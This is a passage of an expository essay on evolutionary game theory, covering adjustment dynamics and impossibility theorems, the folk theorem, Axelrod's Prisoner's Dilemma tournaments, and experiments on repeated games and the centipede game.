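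For example, suppose that each player looks at three people, lists each strategy they use once and picks one from the list at random. A strategy used by 10 per cent of the population is then picked 13.6 per cent of the time. The player copies the chosen strategy with a probability that depends only on its payoff. If two strategies have equal payoffs, each ends up with half the population. If one always pays less, so that players are 10 per cent less likely to copy it, its share still settles at about 39 per cent. The population then stops changing, although it is not at a Nash equilibrium.

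Rules like this one are odd because people keep switching even when every strategy has the same payoff. Mertikopoulos and Viossat therefore also studied imitators who compare payoffs, using rules under which the population stops changing only at Nash equilibria. Dominated strategies can survive under these rules too, but only in games where the population keeps cycling.

Hofbauer and Sandholm agree that people who can see that a strategy is dominated will presumably drop it, whatever rule they usually follow. But they doubt that players in large, complicated games can always see this, because it requires knowing what every strategy would earn in every situation. People are also most likely to rely on rules of thumb in such games.

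### What no adjustment rule can guarantee

The replicator equation fails to reach equilibrium in some games. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved, in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, that no rule always reaches it if players adjust without using each other's payoffs. Under such rules, which they call uncoupled, players may respond to their own payoffs and to what everyone is doing. Imitation within one's own population, reinforcement and best response are all uncoupled. The theorem does not assume that players try to do well, so cleverer uncoupled rules fail too.

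One of their examples has three players, who each choose Left or Right. The first wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. In the only equilibrium, all three choose Left half the time. A slight change to the third player's payoffs can make this player indifferent between Left and Right when the first chooses Left 51 per cent of the time. In the new equilibrium, the first player chooses Left 51 per cent of the time and the others still choose it half the time.

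A rule that always leads to equilibrium must leave the first player at 51 per cent in the new game. The first player's payoffs are the same in both games, and an uncoupled rule ignores the third player's payoffs. The first player must therefore also stay at 51 per cent in the original game, where 51 per cent is a mistake. The same is true of the other two, so no player corrects their own deviation. The equilibrium can attract play only if the rates at which the three players correct their own deviations add up to more than zero. Here they add up to zero, so some small disturbances grow.

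The theorem covers rules in which the current state alone determines the direction of movement, and it leaves aside borderline cases where the pull back to equilibrium is vanishingly weak. It excludes only rules that would succeed in a whole family of games, so a rule may still work in special kinds of game. One example is Matching Pennies, in which one player wants two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Rationality* (Staudigl, 2007) proves that two update rules bring a pair of populations from any start to the equilibrium of half heads and half tails.

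Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) show in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* that when uncoupled players move partly at random, some processes reach approximate equilibria with near certainty. Other uncoupled rules lead to correlated equilibria, in which players base their choices on a shared signal such as a traffic light.

Under Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions, players who know everyone's current strategy and their own payoffs, and who each choose the best reply, are in equilibrium at that moment. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that an uncoupled rule can use the same information but cannot guarantee that players will reach equilibrium.

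### A game that defeats every rule

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) covers adjustment rules that may use any information, including the other players' payoffs. The rules need only be continuous, involve no chance, and leave players at a Nash equilibrium once they are there. In the game below, no such rule converges in the sense the paper defines. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

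| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria: top left, top right, middle right, middle centre, bottom centre and bottom left. Moving through them in that order and then back to top left changes only one player's choice at each step. That player is indifferent between the two choices, so every mixture of them is also an equilibrium, and the equilibria together form a closed ring.

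Milionis and colleagues call a rule convergent if some quantity falls steadily whenever the players are away from equilibrium and is constant around the ring of equilibria. Such a rule would continuously shrink the space of all possible strategy mixes, which has no hole, onto a ring, which has one. That is impossible for the same reason that nobody can shrink a rubber disc onto its rim without tearing it.

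Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), two of whom also worked on the original theorem, point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that much depends on this definition. A rule could pick one equilibrium and move the players straight towards it, stopping if they meet another on the way. The players would then reach an equilibrium from every starting point, even in this game. The rule fails the test only because a small disturbance elsewhere on the ring can send the players towards the chosen equilibrium, so the ring is not level.

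The game is also unusual because it depends on exact ties. Against Middle, all three columns give the same payoff. If payoffs were drawn at random, such ties would almost never occur, and Milionis and colleagues show that in games without them, the rule of heading straight for an equilibrium passes their test. But ties are common in games with several stages, because choices at points that play never reaches don't affect payoffs.

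Milionis and colleagues also extended the result to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. This version does not depend on exact ties, because it holds for a range of games around the original one, but it requires the rule to keep players where they are at every approximate equilibrium. An earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), put the permitted gain at up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. The theorem does not apply to rules that use chance. Players who keep switching to a random mix of strategies will eventually land near an equilibrium, though it may take them an extremely long time.

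A rule that moves players straight to an equilibrium hardly counts as learning, because someone must calculate the equilibrium first. No known method does this quickly in every game, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Biggar and colleagues therefore suggest that the obstacle to reaching equilibrium is the difficulty of computing which way to move. They describe two families of rules that always reach equilibrium in two-player games without ties, and prove that, for both, a quick way to compute each step would overturn widely held beliefs about which problems computers can solve quickly.

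They conjecture that the same is true of every rule that always reaches equilibrium. The difficulty of finding equilibria does not prove this, because a rule with easy steps might need an astronomical number of them. They also show that the usual style of proof in this area is unlikely to settle the question. So nobody has yet ruled out a simple rule that reaches equilibrium in every game without ties, provided that it uses other players' payoffs, chance or memory.

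### As if they were rational

Economists defended the assumption of rationality on evolutionary grounds before evolutionary game theory existed. They argued that firms need not calculate how to maximise profit, because competition will drive out those that don't maximise it, and the survivors will behave as if they had calculated. Mailath asks whether a similar argument justifies Nash equilibrium, and gives a qualified yes. In his view, equilibrium is best seen as the steady state of a community whose members are "myopically groping toward maximizing behavior".

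His strongest argument, like Nash's account of mass action, applies to behaviour that has settled. When conditions are stable, people who could do better by changing have time to find out. This assumes that they can think of the better strategy and that the population is large. In a small population, people would notice that their own choices affected how others played later, and imitation would no longer be a good strategy.

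But the argument doesn't cover populations whose behaviour keeps changing. Mailath answers the complaint that his players are implausibly naive, unable even to notice a cycle, by saying that theorists have to keep their models simple enough to solve. That is a fair defence of a model, but a weaker defence of the claim that real people behave as if they were rational. Real people who noticed a cycle might settle down, or they might try to stay one step ahead of each other and produce more complicated movements.

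In *The Evolutionary Turn in Game Theory* (2001), the economist Robert Sugden argued that economists had kept the conclusions of classical theory and changed only the story behind them. Some theorists' own remarks support him. Hofbauer and Sandholm write that much of economists' early interest in the field arose because it could justify the traditional predictions. Mertikopoulos and Viossat trace the favourable properties of standard imitation models to their origin as models of natural selection, which economists later reinterpreted as models of imitation. On this account, imitators in these models abandon dominated strategies largely because theorists inherited the equation from biology, and nobody had first established that people imitate that way.

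The complaint applies more to the first results than to later ones. Evolutionary models gave little support to backward induction, the classical method of reasoning from the last move. Mailath discusses a 1995 model of the ultimatum game by John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson. One player proposes how to divide a dollar, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Under backward induction, the responder should accept even a cent, so the proposer should offer no more than that. In experiments, responders have turned down as much as 30 cents.

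In the model of Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, both sides learn from payoffs, but at different speeds. A responder who rejects a small offer loses little, so has little reason to change. A proposer whose offer is rejected loses most of the dollar and quickly learns to offer more. Proposers may therefore settle on generous offers before responders have learned to accept small ones, and once the small offers stop, responders get no more chances to learn to accept them. The result is a Nash equilibrium, but not the one that backward induction selects. The experiments alone cannot confirm this explanation, because responders may understand that 30 cents is better than nothing and reject it because they think it unfair.

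## Repeated games with the same partner

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can retaliate against a partner who defects, which can make cooperation worthwhile if neither knows which round will be the last. If they do know, backward induction still leads them to defect in every round. Theorists therefore usually assume that each round is followed by another with a constant probability δ. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or ten rounds if δ is 0.9.

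In the usual version of the game, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the partner gets 0. Suppose Ben plays a rule called Grim, which means he cooperates until Anna defects once and then defects for ever. If Anna always cooperates, her expected total is 3/(1 − δ). If she defects from the start, she gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more, so two Grim players are then in equilibrium, although neither cares about the other's payoff.

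### The folk theorem

Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever δ is, since neither gains by cooperating with a partner who will defect anyway. Many other equilibria exist, and some favour one player. Suppose Anna always cooperates while Ben alternates between cooperating and defecting, and both will defect for ever if either departs from this pattern. Anna averages about 1.5 points a round and Ben about 4. Refusing this arrangement would leave Anna with only about 1 a round. If δ is at least about 0.84, neither can gain by breaking the pattern.

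The folk theorem makes this general. Each player can guarantee at least 1 point a round by defecting. For any pair of average payoffs that some pattern of play could produce and that gives each player more than 1, some equilibrium produces that pair if δ is close enough to 1. The equilibrium can also be subgame perfect, meaning that the players would still want to carry out the punishments if someone broke the pattern. The theorem got its name because versions of it circulated among game theorists before anyone published one. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, credit the published proofs to James Friedman in 1971 and to Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin in 1986.

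Perfectly rational players can thus end up almost anywhere between constant defection and full cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin themselves later called the theory of repeated games "somewhat disappointing" because its predictions were so loose. Eriksson and Lindgren point out in *A simple model of cognitive processing in repeated games* that the theorem leaves open whether players reach an equilibrium, how they get there and which one it is. Researchers study those questions with evolutionary models, in which simple rules with some memory compete in a population.

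### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), recruited entrants, mostly experts in game theory, for a contest between computer programs that played the game. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The entry with the most total points won. Two programs that always cooperated would each get 600 points from a match, and two that always defected would each get 200.

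The winner was the simplest entry, Tit for Tat, submitted by the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores. Tit for Tat averaged 504 points a match, the runner-up 500 and the random program 276. The top eight entries were all "nice" in Axelrod's sense, meaning they never defected first, or did so only in the last few rounds. The lowest-scoring nice entry averaged 472 points, and the highest-scoring of the other entries averaged 401.

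Tit for Tat cannot score more than its partner in any match, because it never defects more often than the partner does. It did well because it scored close to 600 points with each of the other nice entries and did not let the rest exploit it for long.

Axelrod published an analysis of the first round and opened a second to the public, including readers of computer hobby magazines. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes this second round, which had 62 entrants, who no longer knew how long a match would last. Anyone could have submitted Tit for Tat, but only Rapoport did, and it won again.

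In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving 1980 code to run on modern computers and played the tournament 25,000 times. Some programs make random choices, so the winner can change from run to run. Tit for Tat won 63 per cent of the runs, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. Danny Champion's entry, which came second in 1980, usually finished around twelfth. Knight and colleagues found a programming error in it but could not tell whether the error affected the original result.

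Axelrod then used the second tournament to model selection, and he and the biologist William Hamilton presented the model to biologists in a 1981 paper. He treated the entries as a population and made each one's share of the next generation proportional to its present share times its average score. Tit for Tat took the lead, and its share was still growing after 1,000 generations. Paul Harrington's entry, which had come eighth, was the only one in the top 15 that was not nice. It flourished for about 200 generations and then declined because the weak entries it exploited were dying out.

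A small example with δ = 0.9 shows the same thing. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of players who always cooperate, who always defect and who use Tit for Tat. The table gives the expected points in a whole game.

| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

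At first the defectors score most, averaging 24.7 against 23 for Tit for Tat and 20 for the unconditional cooperators. By the fourth generation they make up 41 per cent of the population, but they have displaced many of the cooperators they were exploiting, and Tit for Tat overtakes them. The defectors die out, and the population settles at about 86 per cent Tit for Tat and 14 per cent unconditional cooperators. Selection cannot remove the unconditional cooperators, because with no defectors left the two rules behave identically and both score 30.

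### Does the field decide the winner?

A rule's score depends on which other rules the organiser of a tournament includes. Amnon Rapoport and his co-authors also object to Axelrod's format, measure of success and payoffs. They divided the 15 programs of the first tournament into three groups of five in every possible way, and let the group winners meet in a final. Tit for Tat won only 11 per cent of these two-stage tournaments. The 1980 runner-up, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, won 30 per cent, and an entry by William Stein and Amnon Rapoport won 25 per cent. Ranked by matches won instead of points, Tit for Tat came last.

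Neither result weakens the evolutionary argument much. Strategies spread according to how much they earn, whether or not their partners earn more. The two-stage winners owed their success to a few points gained by defecting in the last two rounds of matches. That works only against opponents who are slow to react and in games whose length everyone knows, and in the second tournament the length was no longer known. The objection about payoffs is harder to answer. Rapoport and colleagues cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

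How well a rule does depends most on the other rules in the tournament. In the reruns by Knight and colleagues, the average entry to the second tournament cooperated 75 per cent of the time, as one would expect, since entrants knew how well Tit for Tat had done and had often designed their programs to cooperate with it. When Knight and colleagues added every possible combination of one to four rules from a library of 209 later ones, Tit for Tat still won between 61 and 85 per cent of the time. But when they added all 209 together, the best original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th. Most of those above it were rules that computers had trained against many opponents.

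### Tit for Tat against every rule

Axelrod and Hamilton also gave an argument that does not depend on who enters. They asked whether any rule could do better than Tit for Tat in a population where everyone else uses it. Because a Tit for Tat player remembers only the last round, a newcomer's partner is always either about to cooperate or about to defect. The best move in each of these two situations is the same every time it comes up, so the newcomer needs to consider only three plans, which are always cooperating, always defecting, and alternating between defecting and cooperating.

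1. Always cooperating earns 3/(1 − δ), the same as Tit for Tat.
2. Always defecting earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ), the same as against Grim. This is no better than cooperating if δ is at least 1/2.
3. Alternating earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − δ²) altogether. This is no better than 3/(1 − δ) if 5 ≤ 3(1 + δ), which means that δ is at least 2/3.

If the chance of another round is at least 2/3, no strategy does better than Tit for Tat in a population that uses it. Between 1/2 and 2/3, Tit for Tat still resists constant defection, but a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating does better, because Tit for Tat returns to cooperation just as that player defects again.

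A population of constant defectors also resists invasion. A lone Tit for Tat player among them scores one point less than they do in the first round and never makes it up. Axelrod and Hamilton proposed that the newcomers might arrive in a cluster, perhaps of relatives, and meet each other more often than they would by chance. With δ = 0.9, a Tit for Tat player gets 30 points from another one and 9 from a defector, while defectors get 10 from each other. The cluster can grow if its members play more than one in 21 of their games with each other. Defectors gain no advantage from clustering in a population of Tit for Tat players, because they do worse with each other than with Tit for Tat players.

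### Mistakes

People sometimes defect by accident or misread what a partner did. If Anna and Ben both use Tit for Tat and Anna defects once by mistake, Ben defects in the next round while Anna copies his earlier cooperation. They then keep taking turns defecting and average 2.5 points each per round. A second mistake may restore mutual cooperation or lead to mutual defection. However rare mistakes are, in a long enough game the pair spends a quarter of the time in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternation. They average 2.25 points, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins.

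One remedy is to forgive some defections. A Generous Tit for Tat player always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after its partner defects. If q is too high, the partner can exploit it. A partner who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 points, but in the next round faces retaliation with probability 1 − q and then gets 0 instead of 3. If another round is almost certain, a single defection brings no net gain as long as 2 ≤ 3(1 − q), so q can be at most 1/3. Constant defection is easier to deter, since it earns 1 + 4q a round, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation while q is below 1/2. If both players forgive a third of defections, a mistake leads on average to only two further defections before they return to full cooperation.

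When δ is lower, players can forgive less often, because the retaliation may never come. The limit on forgiveness becomes 1 − 2/(3δ), which is 26 per cent at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 2/3, where even plain Tit for Tat only just deters defection.

The mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in simulations in 1992 that Tit for Tat could start cooperation in a population of defectors and then be replaced by its generous version. A year later they recommended a different rule, win-stay, lose-shift. A player who uses it repeats the last move after getting 3 or 5 and changes it after getting 0 or 1. If Anna defects by mistake against Ben, who also uses the rule, she gets 5 and defects again, while he gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1 and switch to cooperating, so cooperation resumes two rounds after the mistake. The rule also exploits unconditional cooperators,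 because a player who defects against one by accident gets 5 and keeps defecting.

At the usual payoffs, though, defecting against win-stay, lose-shift gains 2 points now and loses 2 in the next round. Since the next round may not take place, defecting has a slight advantage. If a lone defector got 4.5 points instead of 5, the rule would resist defection when δ is at least 3/4.

Mistakes also change the rankings in Axelrod's second tournament. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 per cent of moves at random, average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of Tit for Tat. It plays much like Tit for Tat but can escape mutual defection and feuds in which the players take turns defecting. Knight and colleagues say the comparison is a little unfair, since many entrants would have written different programs if they had expected mistakes.

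### Why no rule is safe for good

Because Tit for Tat and unconditional cooperation tie, chance can keep changing their shares after selection stops. In the example with δ = 0.9, selection stopped with 14 per cent unconditional cooperators. If chance raises that share above 44 per cent, a defector earns more than the 30 points that everyone else gets, and defection spreads again. In Maynard Smith and Price's simulation, Mice could accumulate among Retaliators and let more aggressive types invade for the same reason.

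In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if the future matters enough. When a strategy plays against itself, some situations never arise. A second strategy can behave differently in those situations without losing anything, and it may do better if a third strategy brings them about. Suppose mutation keeps a few players of Suspicious Tit for Tat in a Tit for Tat population. They defect in the first round and copy their partner afterwards, so they and a Tit for Tat player take turns defecting forever, which gives the Tit for Tat player 23.7 points at δ = 0.9. A player who retaliates only after two defections in a row ignores the first defection and gets 27. Because this more patient strategy also does as well as Tit for Tat against Tit for Tat, it spreads. But it never punishes players who defect every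 other round, so they can exploit it.

Two years later Boyd showed that mistakes can restore stability. If players sometimes err, every situation can come up, so any difference between two rules affects their payoffs. Dal Bó and Fréchette list several other results showing that, under certain conditions, only cooperative rules can be evolutionarily stable.

Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen extended this instability result in the 2010s by studying indirect invasion, in which a neutral mutant spreads by drift and allows another to invade that could not have done so by itself. They found that when the chance of another round is high, every equilibrium can be invaded this way, including constant defection. Among defectors, Suspicious Tit for Tat does as well as constant defection because it has no cooperative moves to copy. Once drift raises its share above about 7 per cent, again with δ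 = 0.9, an ordinary Tit for Tat player earns more than the defectors, and cooperation can begin. In their simulations, populations with a very large choice of rules kept moving in and out of cooperation.

The result also answers the complaint about which rules are entered in a tournament, since García and van Veelen allow a far wider range of rules than any tournament could. But no single rule wins, because the folk theorem leaves a great many equilibria and these models predict how a population moves among them. How much of the time the population cooperates depends on details such as its size, the kinds of mutation and who meets whom.

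### What people do

Early experiments suggested that the prospect of meeting again increased cooperation only modestly. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had people play a single repeated game against a programmed opponent, and first-round cooperation rose from 19 to 36 per cent as the chance of another round went from about 10 to 90 per cent. Later experimenters let people play many such games, each with a new partner, and the effect grew with practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 of these later papers, with 2,415 people and more than 157,000 choices. For Roth and Murnighan's payoffs and the same two chances of another round, they estimate cooperation at 49 and 62 per cent in people's first repeated game, and at 20 and 81 per cent by their fifteenth.

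By the seventh game, 49 per cent of people began by cooperating in treatments where full cooperation was an equilibrium, and 14 per cent did in treatments where it was not. Even where it was an equilibrium, 86 per cent cooperated in one treatment and hardly anyone did in others. So people do not always settle on the equilibrium that is best for everyone, although economists have often assumed that they do.

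Much of the difference depends on how far a cooperator must trust a new partner. If the partner will play either Grim or constant defection, Grim is the better choice only when the partner is likely enough to play it too. With Axelrod's payoffs, the required probability is 50 per cent if δ is 0.6, 20 per cent if it is 0.75 and 6 per cent if it is 0.9. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only where the required probability was well below 50 per cent. People also learn from previous partners. They were 12 percentage points more likely to start a game by cooperating if their last partner had started that way, even though the new partner was usually someone else.

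Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied which rules people follow by asking them to specify complete plans as well as play round by round. Players earned 25 points each when both defected and either 32 or 48 each when both cooperated. When only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. The table gives the percentage of people who chose each of five rules.

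| Chance of another round | Points for mutual cooperation | Always defect | Grim | Tit for Tat | Suspicious Tit for Tat | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | 53 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 0 |
| 50% | 48 | 25 | 36 | 19 | 3 | 3 |
| 75% | 32 | 47 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 75% | 48 | 12 | 35 | 30 | 0 | 8 |
| 90% | 32 | 14 | 17 | 39 | 7 | 2 |
| 95% | 32 | 22 | 6 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Constant defection, Grim and Tit for Tat together account for a majority in every row, though only 53 per cent in the last. The same three rules are also the most common when researchers estimate strategies from ordinary play. Across 17 treatments, by either method, they accounted for a majority in 15. People respond to the payoffs and to the chance of another round roughly as the theory predicts, using very simple rules. Yet Grim, which never cooperates again after a defection, is about as popular as Tit for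 Tat, and hardly anyone uses win-stay, lose-shift, despite its success in simulations.

It is hard to infer strategies from play alone, because a pair who always cooperate never show how they would have responded to a defection. Both may be using Grim, Tit for Tat or unconditional cooperation. The difference can be seen when moves sometimes go wrong. In experiments that Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber published in 2012, a computer reversed up to one in eight of the players' moves. Many of those who cooperated let a first defection pass, and many returned to cooperating after punishing one, much like the strategies that do well in models with mistakes.

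Researchers still dispute whether people follow fixed rules at all. In experiments that let people include chance in their strategies, a majority did so, though with practice they moved towards Tit for Tat, Grim and constant defection. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed 12 experiments and found that randomised behaviour fitted the data best. They distinguish three types of people. Defectors defect with high probability in every round. Cautious and strong cooperators differ in how often they cooperate in the first round, and after that both play a strategy called semi-grim. They usually cooperate after mutual cooperation and usually defect after mutual defection. If only one player defected, they cooperate with the same intermediate probability whichever player it was, whereas a Tit for Tat player would copy the partner's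 last move.

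## Heuristics in place of calculation

Most people follow simple plans with a regular partner, such as Grim or Tit for Tat, that can each be stated in one sentence. These plans are heuristics, rules of thumb that use little of the available information and don't require calculating the best choice. A heuristic can play three roles in an evolutionary model. It can be the strategy that competes, as Tit for Tat was in Axelrod's tournaments. It can be an update rule, such as imitation or reinforcement, which people use to decide whether to change strategy. It can also be a single rule, such as "turn down insulting offers", that a person applies to every game that looks roughly alike.

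A rule that covers many games departs furthest from classical theory, which solves each game separately. Selection could favour such a rule because working out the best choice takes time and attention, and because people often can't tell which game they are in, for instance whether they will meet a stranger again. A rule that does well on average can then beat careful thought, even if it does badly in some games and looks like a mistake to someone who sees only one of those.

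### The centipede game

The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the centipede game in 1981. It is named after a version with a hundred moves. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop or pass while a pile of money grows. Whoever stops ends the game and gets the larger share. The table shows the four-move version from McKelvey and Palfrey's *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992).

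| How the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Second player stops at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| First player stops at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Second player stops at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody stops | $6.40 | $1.60 |

Backward induction predicts that the first player stops at move 1, leaving the players with 50 cents between them. At move 4 the second player would stop, because stopping gives $3.20 and passing gives $1.60. The first player, foreseeing this, would stop at move 3 to get $1.60 instead of $0.80. The second player, foreseeing that, would stop at move 2, so the first player stops at move 1.

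Students at two colleges in Pasadena each played the centipede game nine or ten times for cash, always with a new opponent. EconPort's *The Centipede Game* reports that first players stopped at once in only 7 per cent of the four-move games, 1 per cent of the six-move games and 15 per cent of the higher-stakes games. Of 138 players, only one stopped at every opportunity, while nine passed even at the fourth move, according to *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994) in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*.

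Passing was reasonable, given how others played. At move 3, passing pays more than stopping if the second player passes at move 4 more than one time in seven. In the experiment, about a quarter of the second players who got that far did pass, so passing at move 3 was worth about $2.16 on average, compared with $1.60 for stopping. As in the guessing game, a player who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium would have done worse than one who guessed how real people behave.

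McKelvey and Palfrey first explained the passing by altruism. If players believe that a few opponents are altruists who always pass, selfish players gain by passing early and stopping later. To test this, Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey ran a version of the game with a fixed total. The two shares started equal, and each pass moved a quarter of the smaller share to the larger. Even an altruist has no reason to pass in this version, yet over half the games went past the first move, though all ended early. The three then proposed that people make mistakes, but fewer when mistakes cost more, and that they take others' mistakes into account. In the original game, a selfish first player gains on average by passing at move 3 if second players pass at move 4 more than one time in seven. If second players do so by mistake one time in six, the first player should pass.

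*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) reports that players in later experiments passed much more when the total grew than when it stayed constant. Westveld and Hoff (2010), in *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game*, reanalysed the 281 four-move games and found that they ended earlier as players gained practice, by about 0.07 of a move per game, or a little over half a move across a session. A 2015 replication, *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*, found a somewhat faster drift towards stopping immediately.

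People might pass in the centipede game because they can't reason backward, and results from chess players seemed to support this. In a field experiment reported in *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that 69 per cent of chess players stopped at the first move, including every Grandmaster. But when Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, recruited 206 players at two American tournaments, only 3.9 per cent stopped at the first move, and none of the 16 Grandmasters who moved first did so.

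Levitt and colleagues also had the same people play a race to 100. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, 20, 30 and so on, which a player can discover only by working back from 100. This strategy works regardless of either player's kindness or doubts about the opponent. Nearly 60 per cent of the chess players found the solution, and none of those who played the race perfectly stopped at the first move of the centipede game. Evidently, their ability to reason backward did not decide whether they passed. The results of the two chess experiments still conflict, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

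### Trying everything once

Passing can also spread among people who do no strategic reasoning. *Best experienced payoff dynamics and cooperation in the centipede game* (Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo, 2019) models two large populations, one of first players and one of second players. From time to time, a player tries each plan once, each time against a new opponent, and adopts whichever earned most. If plans tie, the player adopts the one that stops soonest, which favours backward induction. The player doesn't need to know the opponents' payoffs, or even which plan an opponent was following.

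In their version of the game, passing lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 3. With four moves, the payoffs, first player's first, are 0 and 0 if the game ends at move 1, −1 and 3 at move 2, 2 and 2 at move 3, 1 and 5 at move 4, and 4 and 4 if nobody stops.

Suppose that in each population 98 per cent of players stop at the first chance, 1 per cent pass once and then stop, and 1 per cent always pass. Cooperation then spreads.

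1. A first player who tries stopping at once gets 0. One who tries passing once and then stopping usually meets a second player who stops, and gets −1. On average this plan earns −0.94, so a player who knew the averages would never adopt it.
2. Two times in a hundred, however, the trial meets an opponent who passes, and earns 2. That player compares 2 with 0 and adopts the plan. The same happens with always passing, which earns 1 or 4 in its lucky trials.
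3. About 2 per cent of the players who are revising therefore choose each of the cooperative plans, while only 1 per cent of the population uses each. Both shares grow.
4. Second players usually get 0 from every trial, because the opponent stops before they can move. But a trial of a cooperative plan meets a passing opponent 2 per cent of the time and earns at least 2, so these plans spread among second players too.
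5. As more people pass, passing also earns more on average, and it spreads faster.

Each plan must meet its own opponents, because if a player could try all the plans against the same opponent, stopping at the last move would always do at least as well as passing there. With separate opponents, a second player may meet a trusting first player when testing the plan of always passing and a suspicious one when testing a more selfish plan, and so earn more by passing.

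Sandholm and colleagues proved that the state in which everyone stops immediately is unstable in every game with at least three moves. For games of three to six moves, they also proved that exactly one other resting state exists and that it is stable. Numerical work suggests the same for games of up to 20 moves, with nearly everyone passing until the last few moves.

With one trial per plan, only the order of the payoffs matters, and the order is the same in McKelvey and Palfrey's games. So the model's resting state can be compared with the students' play. The table gives the percentage of games that end at each point.

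| Game ends at | Four moves, model | Four moves, students | Six moves, model | Six moves, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Move 2 | 30 | 36 | 0 | 6 |
| Move 3 | 33 | 37 | 11 | 20 |
| Move 4 | 16 | 15 | 30 | 38 |
| Move 5 | – | – | 33 | 25 |
| Move 6 | – | – | 16 | 8 |
| Nobody stops | 9 | 5 | 9 | 1 |

In the four-move game, the model's figures are close to the students' results, considering that it has no adjustable parameters. In the six-move game, the students stopped earlier than the model predicts. The students also became more likely to stop as they gained experience, whereas the model's population shows no such trend once it has settled. The match is a reason to take this kind of learning seriously, but it doesn't show that the students learned this way, and they hardly had time to in ten games.

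Testing each plan more times weakens cooperation only slowly. With 32 trials of each plan in the four-move game, 79 per cent of first players still pass at move 1. About 7 per cent of second players always pass, though stopping at move 4 would never earn them less. The average payoffs of always passing and stopping at move 4 differ by only 0.21, while chance shifts the measured difference by about 0.37 either way, so the worse plan looks better in 28 per cent of comparisons. With still more trials, the population often cycles. At 200 trials per plan, the share of first players who pass at move 1 swings between 16 and 45 per cent.

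Players who try each action and choose the one with the higher average payoff can sustain cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if they try each action more than once. Suppose a small share x of the population cooperates, and the payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when a defector meets a cooperator. After one trial of each action, cooperation looks better only if the player met a cooperator when cooperating and a defector when defecting. That happens with probability x(1 − x), which is less than x, so cooperation dies out. With two trials of each action, a share of about 2x of the revising players meet a cooperator in one of their two cooperative trials. They average 1.5 from cooperating, compared with 1 from defecting against two defectors, so cooperation grows while it is rare. In *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma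 Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2020) proved that with more than one trial, and if the gain from defecting isn't too large, the population settles at a cooperation rate between 28 and 50 per cent.

### One rule for many games

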